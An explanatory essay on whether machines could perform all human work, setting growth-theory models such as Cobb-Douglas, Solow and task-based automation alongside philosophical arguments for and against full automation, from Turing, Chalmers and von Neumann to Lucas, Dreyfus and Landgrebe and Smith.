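# Whether machines could do all human work, and what that would mean for economic growth

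## The question and the economics behind it

Economists divide most of what goes into production into capital and labour. Capital is the things people have made in order to make other things, such as machines, buildings and computers. Labour is the work people do. A society can build more capital by setting aside part of what it produces, but it cannot build more workers, and much of the theory of economic growth depends on that difference. The claim at issue is that people could one day build a capital good that does everything a human worker does, which would remove the difference.

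Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford University, said in a 2021 podcast interview that he would be surprised if, given long enough, nobody found a way to make "capital that could do everything a human can do" (Hear This Idea, *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). In the same answer, he said he thought an explosion of growth was unlikely within a hundred years.

Trammell accepted that a machine could do all human work but doubted the date. These views are consistent, because the claim that such a machine is possible is separate from the claim that it will come soon, or by some stated date. A third claim is that the machine is affordable, meaning that somebody can build and run it for less than it costs to employ the people it replaces.

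People most often skip the claim about cost. Trammell borrowed an example from the economist Robin Hanson in which engineers already know how to make the perfect robot, but each one costs a billion dollars. The machine would be possible, but firms would go on hiring people as before. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) gives an example at the other extreme, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Robot bodies are already in that price range; the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. But the calculation leaves out power, repairs and computing, and it assumes that the robot can do the worker's job, which the low price of a robot body does not show.

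### What counts as everything

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. This definition doesn't cover physical work, so a system that meets it might diagnose a leaking boiler from a photograph but be unable to fix it. A human-equivalent machine must do both mental and physical work, though it may be a set of machines and need not look like a person. Full substitution means that such machines can replace human labour in every task, at some stated cost.

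AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports forecasts from 352 researchers for two milestones. The first was machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", was the point at which machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Respondents put the second far later, with an average 50 percent chance only after 122 years, even though the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Both definitions also include the phrase "better and more cheaply", so neither separates whether automation is possible from whether it is affordable.

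A 2019 survey, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a less demanding definition for most of its respondents, requiring only that machines together do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition has no cost condition, and machines can meet it without doing the last tenth of tasks. Whether that last tenth matters is one of the main disputes in the subject.

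In some jobs, being a person is part of the service. The surveys' instructions excluded these jobs, giving jury service as the example. Trammell calls such services "human-intrinsic" in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. A robot that plays the violin as well as any soloist is still not a human soloist. Strictly speaking, then, no machine can do everything a human does, by definition. This affects growth only if people spend a large part of their income on such services. At present, all of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1 percent of American output.

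*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) therefore uses a looser test. Every good or service must either be possible to automate or have a machine-made alternative that buyers treat as a fairly close substitute, so an economy could pass the test and still have live concerts by human musicians.

### Capital, technology and diminishing returns

In a barber shop, the chair and scissors are capital, and the barber's time is labour. Capital can grow in quantity or quality. CCCOnline's textbook chapter *Components of Economic Growth* gives the example of having more computers of the same kind or having better ones. Trammell pictures the economy as one machine that takes in capital and labour each year and produces goods. People consume most of the goods and invest the rest, feeding it back in as new capital.

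Meanwhile, some of the old capital wears out or goes out of date, which is called depreciation. If people invest a fraction s of output Y, and a fraction d of the capital stock K depreciates each year, the stock changes by sY − dK a year. Trammell and Patel mention 5 to 10 percent a year as the old rule of thumb for d, compared with 30 percent for GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. At that rate, an owner of $100 million worth of GPUs has to spend $30 million a year to keep the stock at the same value.

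Economists use "technology" to mean whatever lets the same capital and labour produce more. This causes some confusion, because a washing machine counts as capital, while the knowledge of how to make one counts as technology. A better layout for the laundry is also technology.

A production function ties these together. The standard one, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

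where L is labour, A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight of capital. Textbooks usually put a at about one third. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If capital alone doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), which is 1.26, so twice the equipment brings only 26 percent more goods. To double output with the same workforce takes eight times the capital, and to raise it tenfold takes a thousand times. These are diminishing returns, and they fit common sense. Trammell's example is an office that gives its staff bigger and bigger desks.

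Robert Solow built a theory of growth on this in 1956. Keep the number of workers fixed and write k for capital per worker. Each year k changes by

s A k^a − d k

The first term is new investment, which flattens out as k rises because of diminishing returns. The second is depreciation, which rises in a straight line, so the two eventually meet. With A = 1, a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital per worker settles at 8 units and output per worker at 2. Investment and depreciation are then both 0.4 a year, and growth stops. If everyone saves 40 percent instead, capital per worker climbs to nearly 23 units and output per worker rises 41 percent, to about 2.8, before growth stops again. A higher saving rate therefore makes people richer but raises growth only temporarily.

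Only A can do that. If technology improves at a steady rate g, capital grows as fast as output, and output per worker grows at g/(1 − a). *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from this result. With a at one third, technology growth of 1.33 percent a year raises output per worker by 2 percent a year, roughly the rate in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Part of that 2 percent comes from extra capital, but the capital is worth adding only because technology keeps improving. Without that improvement, growth would eventually stop.

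The Solow model also shows when a robot that is possible to build becomes affordable. In the model, wages rise with output per worker as long as technology improves, so a robot whose price stays fixed, however high, gets cheaper every year relative to the worker it could replace. Trammell and Korinek calculate that using the robot becomes worthwhile once capital per worker exceeds a/(1 − a) times the price of a robot that does one worker's job. If a is one third, that threshold is half the robot's price.

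For example, if capital per worker is $500,000 today and grows by 2 percent a year, a $1 million robot would be worth buying today, a $10 million robot in a little under 120 years, and the billion-dollar robot in about 350. On this argument, if the machine is possible at any price, it will eventually be affordable, provided that growth continues and the robot's price does not rise along with wages. That could still take centuries unless engineers bring the price down.

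### How easily capital replaces labour

So far capital has helped workers without replacing them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of it relative to the other.

Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution close to zero, because people want equal numbers of each however cheap left shoes become. Rival soft drinks have an elasticity above 1, because many drinkers will switch when one brand gets cheaper or a new one appears. Forethought reports that Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, as other drinks multiplied. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and its owners receive a growing share of spending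 as the other input becomes more plentiful. When it is above 1, the plentiful input can increasingly replace the scarce one, and the growing share goes to the plentiful input's owners instead.

The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly 1. It is a special case of a more general formula,

Y = (a K^r + (1 − a) L^r)^(1/r)

in which the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). The write-up that accompanies the Hear This Idea interview uses a version with r = −1, an elasticity of one half, in which output is proportional to KL/(K + L). Start there with equal amounts of the two inputs and add capital without end: output never quite doubles. At r = 1 the two inputs are perfect substitutes and output is a plain weighted sum of them. Each new machine then adds as much as the one before, diminishing returns are gone, and capital can drive growth without help from better technology.

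In today's economy, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, or at most equal to 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital owners, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

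The best-known dissenter is the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the elasticity has long been above 1. His evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce relative to output and yet its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital heavily in those years, and that housing makes the figures harder to interpret. Their better argument is that if machines had been able to substitute for workers all along, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate. Growth at the frontier has instead been roughly steady for centuries.

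The elasticity estimates are less informative about the future because they are based on looms, lorries and office computers, all of which needed somebody to run them. A human-equivalent machine would change the elasticity.

### The labour share

The elasticity also determines how income is divided. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in a Federal Reserve database, defines it for any sector as compensation divided by the value of output. In a competitive market, employers pay each input what its last unit adds to the value of output. Under Cobb-Douglas, this makes the labour share exactly 1 − a, so if a is one third, the labour share is two thirds.

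For most of the twentieth century this fitted well. The economist Nicholas Kaldor noted in 1957 that both the growth rate and the labour share hold roughly steady over long periods, and theorists have built their models around these "Kaldor facts" ever since. The widely quoted figure of about 60 percent for the United States is out of date. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share was 60 to 65 percent after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts a series that peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter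 2026*.

A different measure, the share of gross domestic income that goes to pay and benefits, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

The decline is not good evidence that machines are replacing people. It started two decades before the current AI systems, and income that does not go to workers can go to landowners or to firms with little competition as well as to owners of machines. The decline does suggest that one third may be too low a value for a. If all income that does not go to labour went to capital, a would now be about 0.47. Doubling the capital stock would then raise output by 39 percent instead of 26, so returns would still diminish, but more slowly.

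### Output as a set of tasks

Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) offers a reason why the weight of capital, a, could change. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues present, output is the product of many tasks, each with its own weight. A unit of labour performs one unit of any task that still needs people. Once people know how to mechanise a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. Multiplying all the tasks together gives the Cobb-Douglas function again, but a is now the combined weight of the tasks that machines do, so it rises as more tasks are automated.

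Growth per worker is still g/(1 − a), where g is technology growth and a is the share of tasks, by weight, that machines do. If g stays at 1.33 percent a year and a rises from a third to half, growth per worker rises from 2 percent a year to 2.7. At nine tenths it is about 13 percent, and in the formula it increases without limit as a approaches 1.

Zeira himself was trying to explain why some countries stay so much poorer than others. The innovations in his model save labour but require more capital, so producers adopt them only where productivity is high. A machine that costs $10,000 a year to own and replaces one worker saves money where that worker earns $40,000, but not where the wage is $3,000. The same invention can therefore be used in one country and not in another, which widens the gap between them.

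Aghion and colleagues point out that the simple version fits history poorly. Mechanisation has been under way for two hundred years, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen throughout, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people may invent new tasks for themselves about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones left to people are weak links that limit total output.

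### Where informed people part

Some people argue that machines could never do all human work, either because certain work is human by its nature or because no machine will match people at it, whatever the price.

Some of those who accept the possibility expect explosive growth, with world output rising by something like 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. Trammell and Korinek make the theoretical case that machines able to replace labour in production could also build more of themselves, though they don't estimate how likely this is. The AI Frontiers article is far less reserved about explosive growth.

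Others accept that machines may take over nearly every task but expect growth to rise much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that the productivity of capital on a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so automating tasks has brought large gains. They nonetheless find that weak links, the tasks where productivity improves slowly, limit how fast growth can accelerate.

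Some people think a machine that could do all human work is possible but distant. This view is compatible with any forecast of what happens afterwards. Trammell was close to it in 2021. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar view from the 774 researchers who answered its question on full automation of labour. Their combined forecast, from 2023, gave full automation a 50 percent chance by 2116. A year earlier, the 50 percent date from the same question was 2164.

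## The case that machines could do all human work

The argument that a human-equivalent machine is possible starts from the workers who already exist.

1. A human worker is a physical system.
2. Everything a worker does on the job results from physical processes in the brain and body.
3. No known law of physics limits those processes, or others with the same results, to living tissue.
4. Therefore a system that people build could, in principle, do the same work.

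The case depends mainly on the claim that human work doesn't require living tissue. This is harder to establish than the claim that a worker's actions have physical causes, since biologists already treat the body as a physical system and anyone who doubts those causes has to explain what else moves the worker's hands. Nerves and muscles consist of ordinary atoms, and scientists know of no step in thinking or moving that only a living cell could carry out, but somebody might still discover one.

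The conclusion includes no price or date, so even Hanson's billion-dollar robot would satisfy it. The argument also includes no method for building such a machine, which is a more serious gap because people may be unable to make a machine that is physically possible.

### What a computer can imitate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked what a general-purpose computer could imitate. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether "imaginable computers" could do well in this test, even if those of 1950 could not.

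Turing's answer begins with machines that jump from one definite state to another, as a light switch does. One example is a wheel that clicks through three positions and lights a lamp in one of them, with a lever that can stop it. A short table can list what follows each combination of wheel position and lever setting, and a digital computer that stores the table can predict what the wheel will do next. With enough memory and speed, it can do the same for any machine of this kind. Turing called such computers universal. Engineers can give one a new job by writing a new program instead of designing a new computer, so the same capital good can move from one occupation to another.

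Turing conceded that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine like a digital computer, since a small change in one nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He answered that a good imitation does not require exact prediction. Suppose an analogue machine gives a slightly different figure each time someone asks it for the value of π. A digital computer cannot predict the next figure, but it can answer 3.14 a little over half the time and give nearby values otherwise, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an employer who replaces a bookkeeper does not need the new one to make the same mistakes.

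The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a simple abstract computer, the Turing machine, can do any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. People sometimes cite the thesis as proof that a computer can do whatever a brain does, but it covers only this kind of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing's student Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that a Turing machine can also simulate any mechanical device that works in discrete steps, without randomness, and satisfies four axioms. A noisy, continuous brain may not meet these conditions.

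The physicist David Deutsch proposed a much broader principle: a universal computer could perfectly simulate any physical system that finite resources can produce. *Fundamental Physics and Computation* lists it alongside an opposing thesis, named after Bruno Scarpellini and Roger Penrose, that some physical phenomena involve computing power beyond any Turing machine's. Both are conjectures about nature. If Deutsch is right, a computer with enough time and memory could do the thinking in any job. Even if he is wrong and some of that thinking is beyond computers, another kind of machine could still do it.

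### Copying a brain or repeating evolution

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) relies on that last possibility to defend two arguments that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.

Chalmers's emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions obey laws. He also claims that people will one day be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such an emulation would be a human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort prevents it.

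The doubtful step is that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it by claiming that physical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes, and by citing the steady growth of biological knowledge. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) gives the less encouraging example of the worm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 100 billion. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. This suggests that emulating a brain takes far more than a wiring diagram, though it doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

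Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so his view does not rule out engineers building a device that uses the same processes. An opponent who rejects the argument altogether has to hold that something non-physical influences behaviour and that nobody could reproduce its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not think the matter entirely settled.

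His evolutionary argument doesn't depend on understanding the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, by keeping whatever variations happened to work. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce something similar, and much faster.

This argument is weaker if human intelligence depended on an extraordinary run of accidents, because people might not be able to repeat them. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weaker evidence against this possibility than it seems, because any species that asks how likely intelligence is must live on a planet where it evolved, however rare such planets are. But luck is a problem only for people who try to repeat evolution blindly, and engineers can study a working brain instead of starting from nothing.

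Turing had suggested something close to this in 1950. He guessed that a program able to pass his test might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, 60 programmers would need 50 years to write it. He thought it more promising to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it. An experimenter would try different child programs and keep the better ones, as natural selection does, but could also trace the cause of a weakness and correct it. AI systems now get most of their abilities from training.

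The evolutionary argument also applies to the body, which Turing deliberately left out of his test. His interrogator cannot see or touch the contestants, and he hoped only that machines would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". A roofer's work needs balance and grip as well as judgement. Evolution produced balance and grip too, and engineers can apply the principles of a human hand using other materials.

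### Machines that build themselves

A human-equivalent machine must be able to build machines, including more machines like itself, because people do that work today. This would make it an accumulable input, meaning that investment can increase its stock. A machine that builds its equal can seem paradoxical, because a factory is usually more complicated than anything it makes. If every machine could build only simpler ones, people would always have to make the most complicated machines.

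John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, showed how to avoid the paradox. His design has three working parts:

- A is a builder that can construct any machine from a description of it.
- B is a copier that can duplicate any description.
- C is a controller that has A build the machine, has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and sets it loose.

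A, B and C together form D, and the complete machine is D with a description of D inside it. When the machine runs, A builds a second D, B copies the description, and C inserts the copy into the second D. The result is identical to the original machine. The description covers only D, and B can copy it without interpreting it, so it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

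Von Neumann then added that if the description covers both D and another machine, F, the system will build F as well as a copy of itself. This variation matters most to an economist because F could be a tractor or a loom, so the system can multiply while producing goods for sale.

The proof applies to an artificial world, in which von Neumann's machine sits in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of ready-made parts and picks out what it needs. A real machine would depend on mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, all of which would also have to run without people. In practice, a whole industrial economy would have to copy itself, and the proof doesn't show how long each copy would take. But it does refute the logical objection. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler ones, while machines above it can build equally or more complex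 ones.

In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann raised a different worry. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any function that somebody can describe exactly. Von Neumann suspected that a network designed this way to do everything the brain does would be much larger than the brain, and possibly "too large to fit into the physical universe". If every machine that could do a brain's work were that large, none could be built, even though such machines are possible in theory.

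### How much computing a brain's work takes

In a report, Carlsmith tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. One of the sample tasks is to review a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. Carlsmith measured speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

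The method Carlsmith trusts most, summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts with the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is that modeling learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would not add much to this, though learning in particular could require more computation.

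The range covers a factor of ten thousand, so Carlsmith tried other methods as a check. One method starts with the computation software uses to approximate something the brain does, then scales it up to the whole brain. A program that classifies ten images a second, about as fast as people can, needs roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that human-level recognition would take a hundred times more, and that it uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain's capacity. This implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith describes these inputs as "very made-up", and similar calculations based on the retina gave results from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

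A third approach looks for an upper limit in physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform no more than about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. The brain may not work through operations of that kind, so this is not a strict limit on what a computer would need to match it. But several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement was probably far lower. Carlsmith also mentions estimates based on how fast information moves around the brain, which range from 10^14 or less to 3 × 10^17, but had not checked them.

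Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. The report's main example of an AI chip was Nvidia's V100, which ran at up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so a single chip matches Carlsmith's central estimate, and newer chips are faster.

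The uncertainty matters far more for cost than for physical possibility. At the V100's speed and price, 10^15 FLOP/s takes ten chips and costs $100,000, 10^17 costs $10 million, and 10^21 costs $100 billion. All of these computers are physically possible, but only the cheapest could compete with an office worker's salary.

A computer also needs more than speed. Carlsmith leaves aside memory and the rate at which data can move, either of which can limit a fast chip. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture but 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. Someone also has to find the right software. Chips that reach the central estimate have been on sale for several years, yet people still do most of the world's work, so either something other than raw speed is the main obstacle or the estimate is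 too low.

### Consciousness and division of labour

None of this requires the machine to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself following written rules to produce the right answers in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. Yet Searle (2002) also accepted that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain. His objection is about what goes on inside the machine, but a firm that needs a contract translated from Chinese is paying for the translation. The exceptions are human-intrinsic services, such as live concerts, where customers want a human to do the work. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

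Machines could do all human work without any single machine doing every job. They could specialize as people do, with some working as surgeons and others as roofers. But a collection of machines that each do one task well might not be able to replace a worker. In an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell repeats an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to email him about a problem with economic models and then discuss it with him on a video call. An AI could perhaps have written the email better and faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing the email herself was quicker.

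In that case, automating the email alone would save nothing. Machines that split the work would have to pass knowledge from one task to the next about as well as a person remembers it. This makes the engineering harder, but the physical argument still holds because it starts from whole workers, and Mishkin is a physical system that can handle both the email and the call.

### Economists on the possibility

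Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, believed early on that machines could do all human work. Reasoning from existing computer programs, he said in a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020)). By 1965 he had extended the claim beyond mental problems, predicting that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020)).

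The predicted date was wrong, but that is mainly evidence against extrapolating from early programs. The physical argument doesn't depend on those programs or predict a date.

Although Simon was one of the boldest believers in full automation, he forecast fairly ordinary economic growth. In *The Shape of Automation*, a book from the same period, he expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, some time after 2000. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), noted that this assumed growth of only 3 percent a year. Heilbroner extended the projection to $224,000 a century ahead and doubted that people would want to consume so much. Neither Simon's forecast nor Heilbroner's doubt follows from the physical argument, which contains no economics.

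Growth theorists now assume that full automation is possible. Trammell describes taking a standard model, "swap[ping] out the Ls with Ks", and seeing what happens to growth when capital does what labour used to do. Whether anyone will build such capital is a separate question, and Trammell has become more definite about it since 2021. In the Epoch AI interview, he thought 50 years was long enough to develop robots and AI that can do what people can do, but acknowledged that it might not happen.

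## The case that some human work cannot be mechanised

Most people who deny that machines could do all human work accept that human workers are physical systems. They do not accept that people could therefore build another physical system to do the same work. When they say that some work cannot be mechanised, they may mean that no machine could do it, that present methods will never produce a machine that could, or that such a machine could exist but people have no way of finding out how to make it. Writers often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

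The history of life is a useful check on all these arguments. Evolution produced human workers from ordinary matter, without anyone designing them or understanding how they worked, so any argument that implies this was impossible must be mistaken. But an argument could pass this check if it applied only to digital computers, or only to what engineers can build in decades rather than billions of years.

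### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a formula, usually called G, inside any system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that covers simple arithmetic and never contradicts itself. G amounts to the statement "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the rules could prove G, the system would contradict itself. They therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

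The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes minds different from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his description of a machine as "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". He concluded that for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, there is a statement G that the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true.

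Roger Penrose later turned this into a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a mathematician's abilities are exactly those of some system F. Mathematicians trust their own reasoning, so this one trusts F and can add the statement "I am F" to get a larger system, F′. Gödel's method then gives a truth that F′ cannot prove but the mathematician can see. Penrose concludes that the mathematician's abilities are not those of F.

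Critics reject the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel proved that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system never contradicts itself, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a human mind. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared. Feeling sure that a system is consistent isn't enough either. Gottlob Frege was confident in his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction.

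Lucas answered that people who contradict themselves have only made a mistake, which they correct once they notice it. But a machine can also make mistakes and correct them. The statements it has made at any moment are then no longer the theorems of one consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to them directly. A well-known joke about Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but this does not show that Lucas is a machine and everyone else isn't.

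The limit also seems to matter little in practice. Mathematicians can write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean is a formal system, so by Gödel's theorem there are truths that nobody can prove in it. Lucas never denied that machines could prove theorems, so this doesn't refute him, but it is hard to name a paying job that depends on the truths he had in mind.

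Even a sound version of the argument would rule out only computer programs. Mathematicians' brains evolved and are made of matter, so engineers could still try to build a device that uses the same physical processes.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, pointed out that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. To correct a given lean, a cyclist steers into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help anyone stay upright.

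The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related case against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers then were mostly trying to capture thought in explicit symbols and logical rules. Dreyfus expected this to fail because people don't think that way. As Landgrebe and Smith put his point in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), a logical statement of a thought is only the end-product of a tiny fraction of the mental activity behind it. A chess master, for example, sees a good move first and works out the reasons afterwards, if at all.

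David Autor, an economist at MIT, applied the idea to labour markets in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). His examples of tacit skill included cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has spelled out, so computers took over work that people could describe step by step, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They made much less headway with management, which takes judgement, or with cleaning, which takes dexterity and common sense. The jobs that were hard to automate were at the top and bottom of the pay scale, which helps to explain why employment in rich countries had shifted away from the middle.

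Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, although nobody has ever written down the rules for doing so. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training shows it examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can often handle cases it hasn't seen. Whatever rule it uses is spread across all those numbers, and the engineers who trained it usually can't state that rule any better than a cyclist can explain how to balance.

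Autor expected machines to learn from examples but was unsure how far this would go. He thought a network might learn from photographs what chairs usually look like, yet fail to recognise an unusual one because it had not learned that chairs are for sitting on. His doubt was reasonable in 2014, but it was about how well machines would learn, whereas Dreyfus had originally criticised machines that did not learn at all.

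The argument from know-how worked against the methods of 1972, and Dreyfus deserves credit for that, but it was never a good argument that no machine could have the skill. Animals evolved balance and grip without anybody describing either, and children learn the grammar of their native language years before they can explain any of its rules.

A remaining practical difficulty is that a network needs examples, and people have recorded some skills far more thoroughly than others. There are billions of pages of text to learn from, but almost nobody has recorded the pressure of a plumber's fingers on a corroded joint. Collecting that information, or letting robots practise until they no longer need it, could be slow and expensive.

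### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, make a much stronger claim than Dreyfus did. They argue that, for mathematical reasons, no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person.

Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, in a technical sense that also covers the weather and the stock market. Its parts change their functions, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, a constant supply of energy stops it from settling into a stable state, and small initial differences can grow into large ones. They hold that nobody can build an adequate predictive model of such a system, however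 fast computers become, and compare the hope of building one to the hope of building a perpetual motion machine.

Much of the mathematics concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give an example of a process that is not ergodic, a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the expected gain is 5 percent a round, but a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 0.9. If many gamblers start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, their expected average is about $13,000, because a few of them win enormous sums. A gambler with the typical 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with 52 cents.

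Machine learning relies on averages over past data. A network that makes few errors on its training examples will keep making few errors only if new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never happens in human affairs, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways not found in past data.

Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists, so their case does not depend on minds being immaterial. They answer the argument from physics by saying that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody could ever measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one brain's path through one history, and would not predict an open world any better than the original brain could. Most of this bears on whether people could find out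 how to build such a machine, and does not show that the machine could not exist.

In a *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) points out that "emulation" can mean copying a particular system or producing a realistic example of its kind. Forecasting where a particular hurricane will come ashore requires a very accurate model of that hurricane, but generating a realistic hurricane requires much less, and meteorologists do it routinely. Likewise, uploading one person's mind might require an impossibly exact copy, but a firm that wants its accounts done only needs something with an accountant's abilities.

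Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. For example, nobody can reliably beat the stock market, and when a hurricane approaches, people turn to computer models, which are imperfect but the best tools available. If people can get by with rough models, machines could too. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* similarly objects that Landgrebe and Smith establish only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one, and that perfect models may not be necessary.

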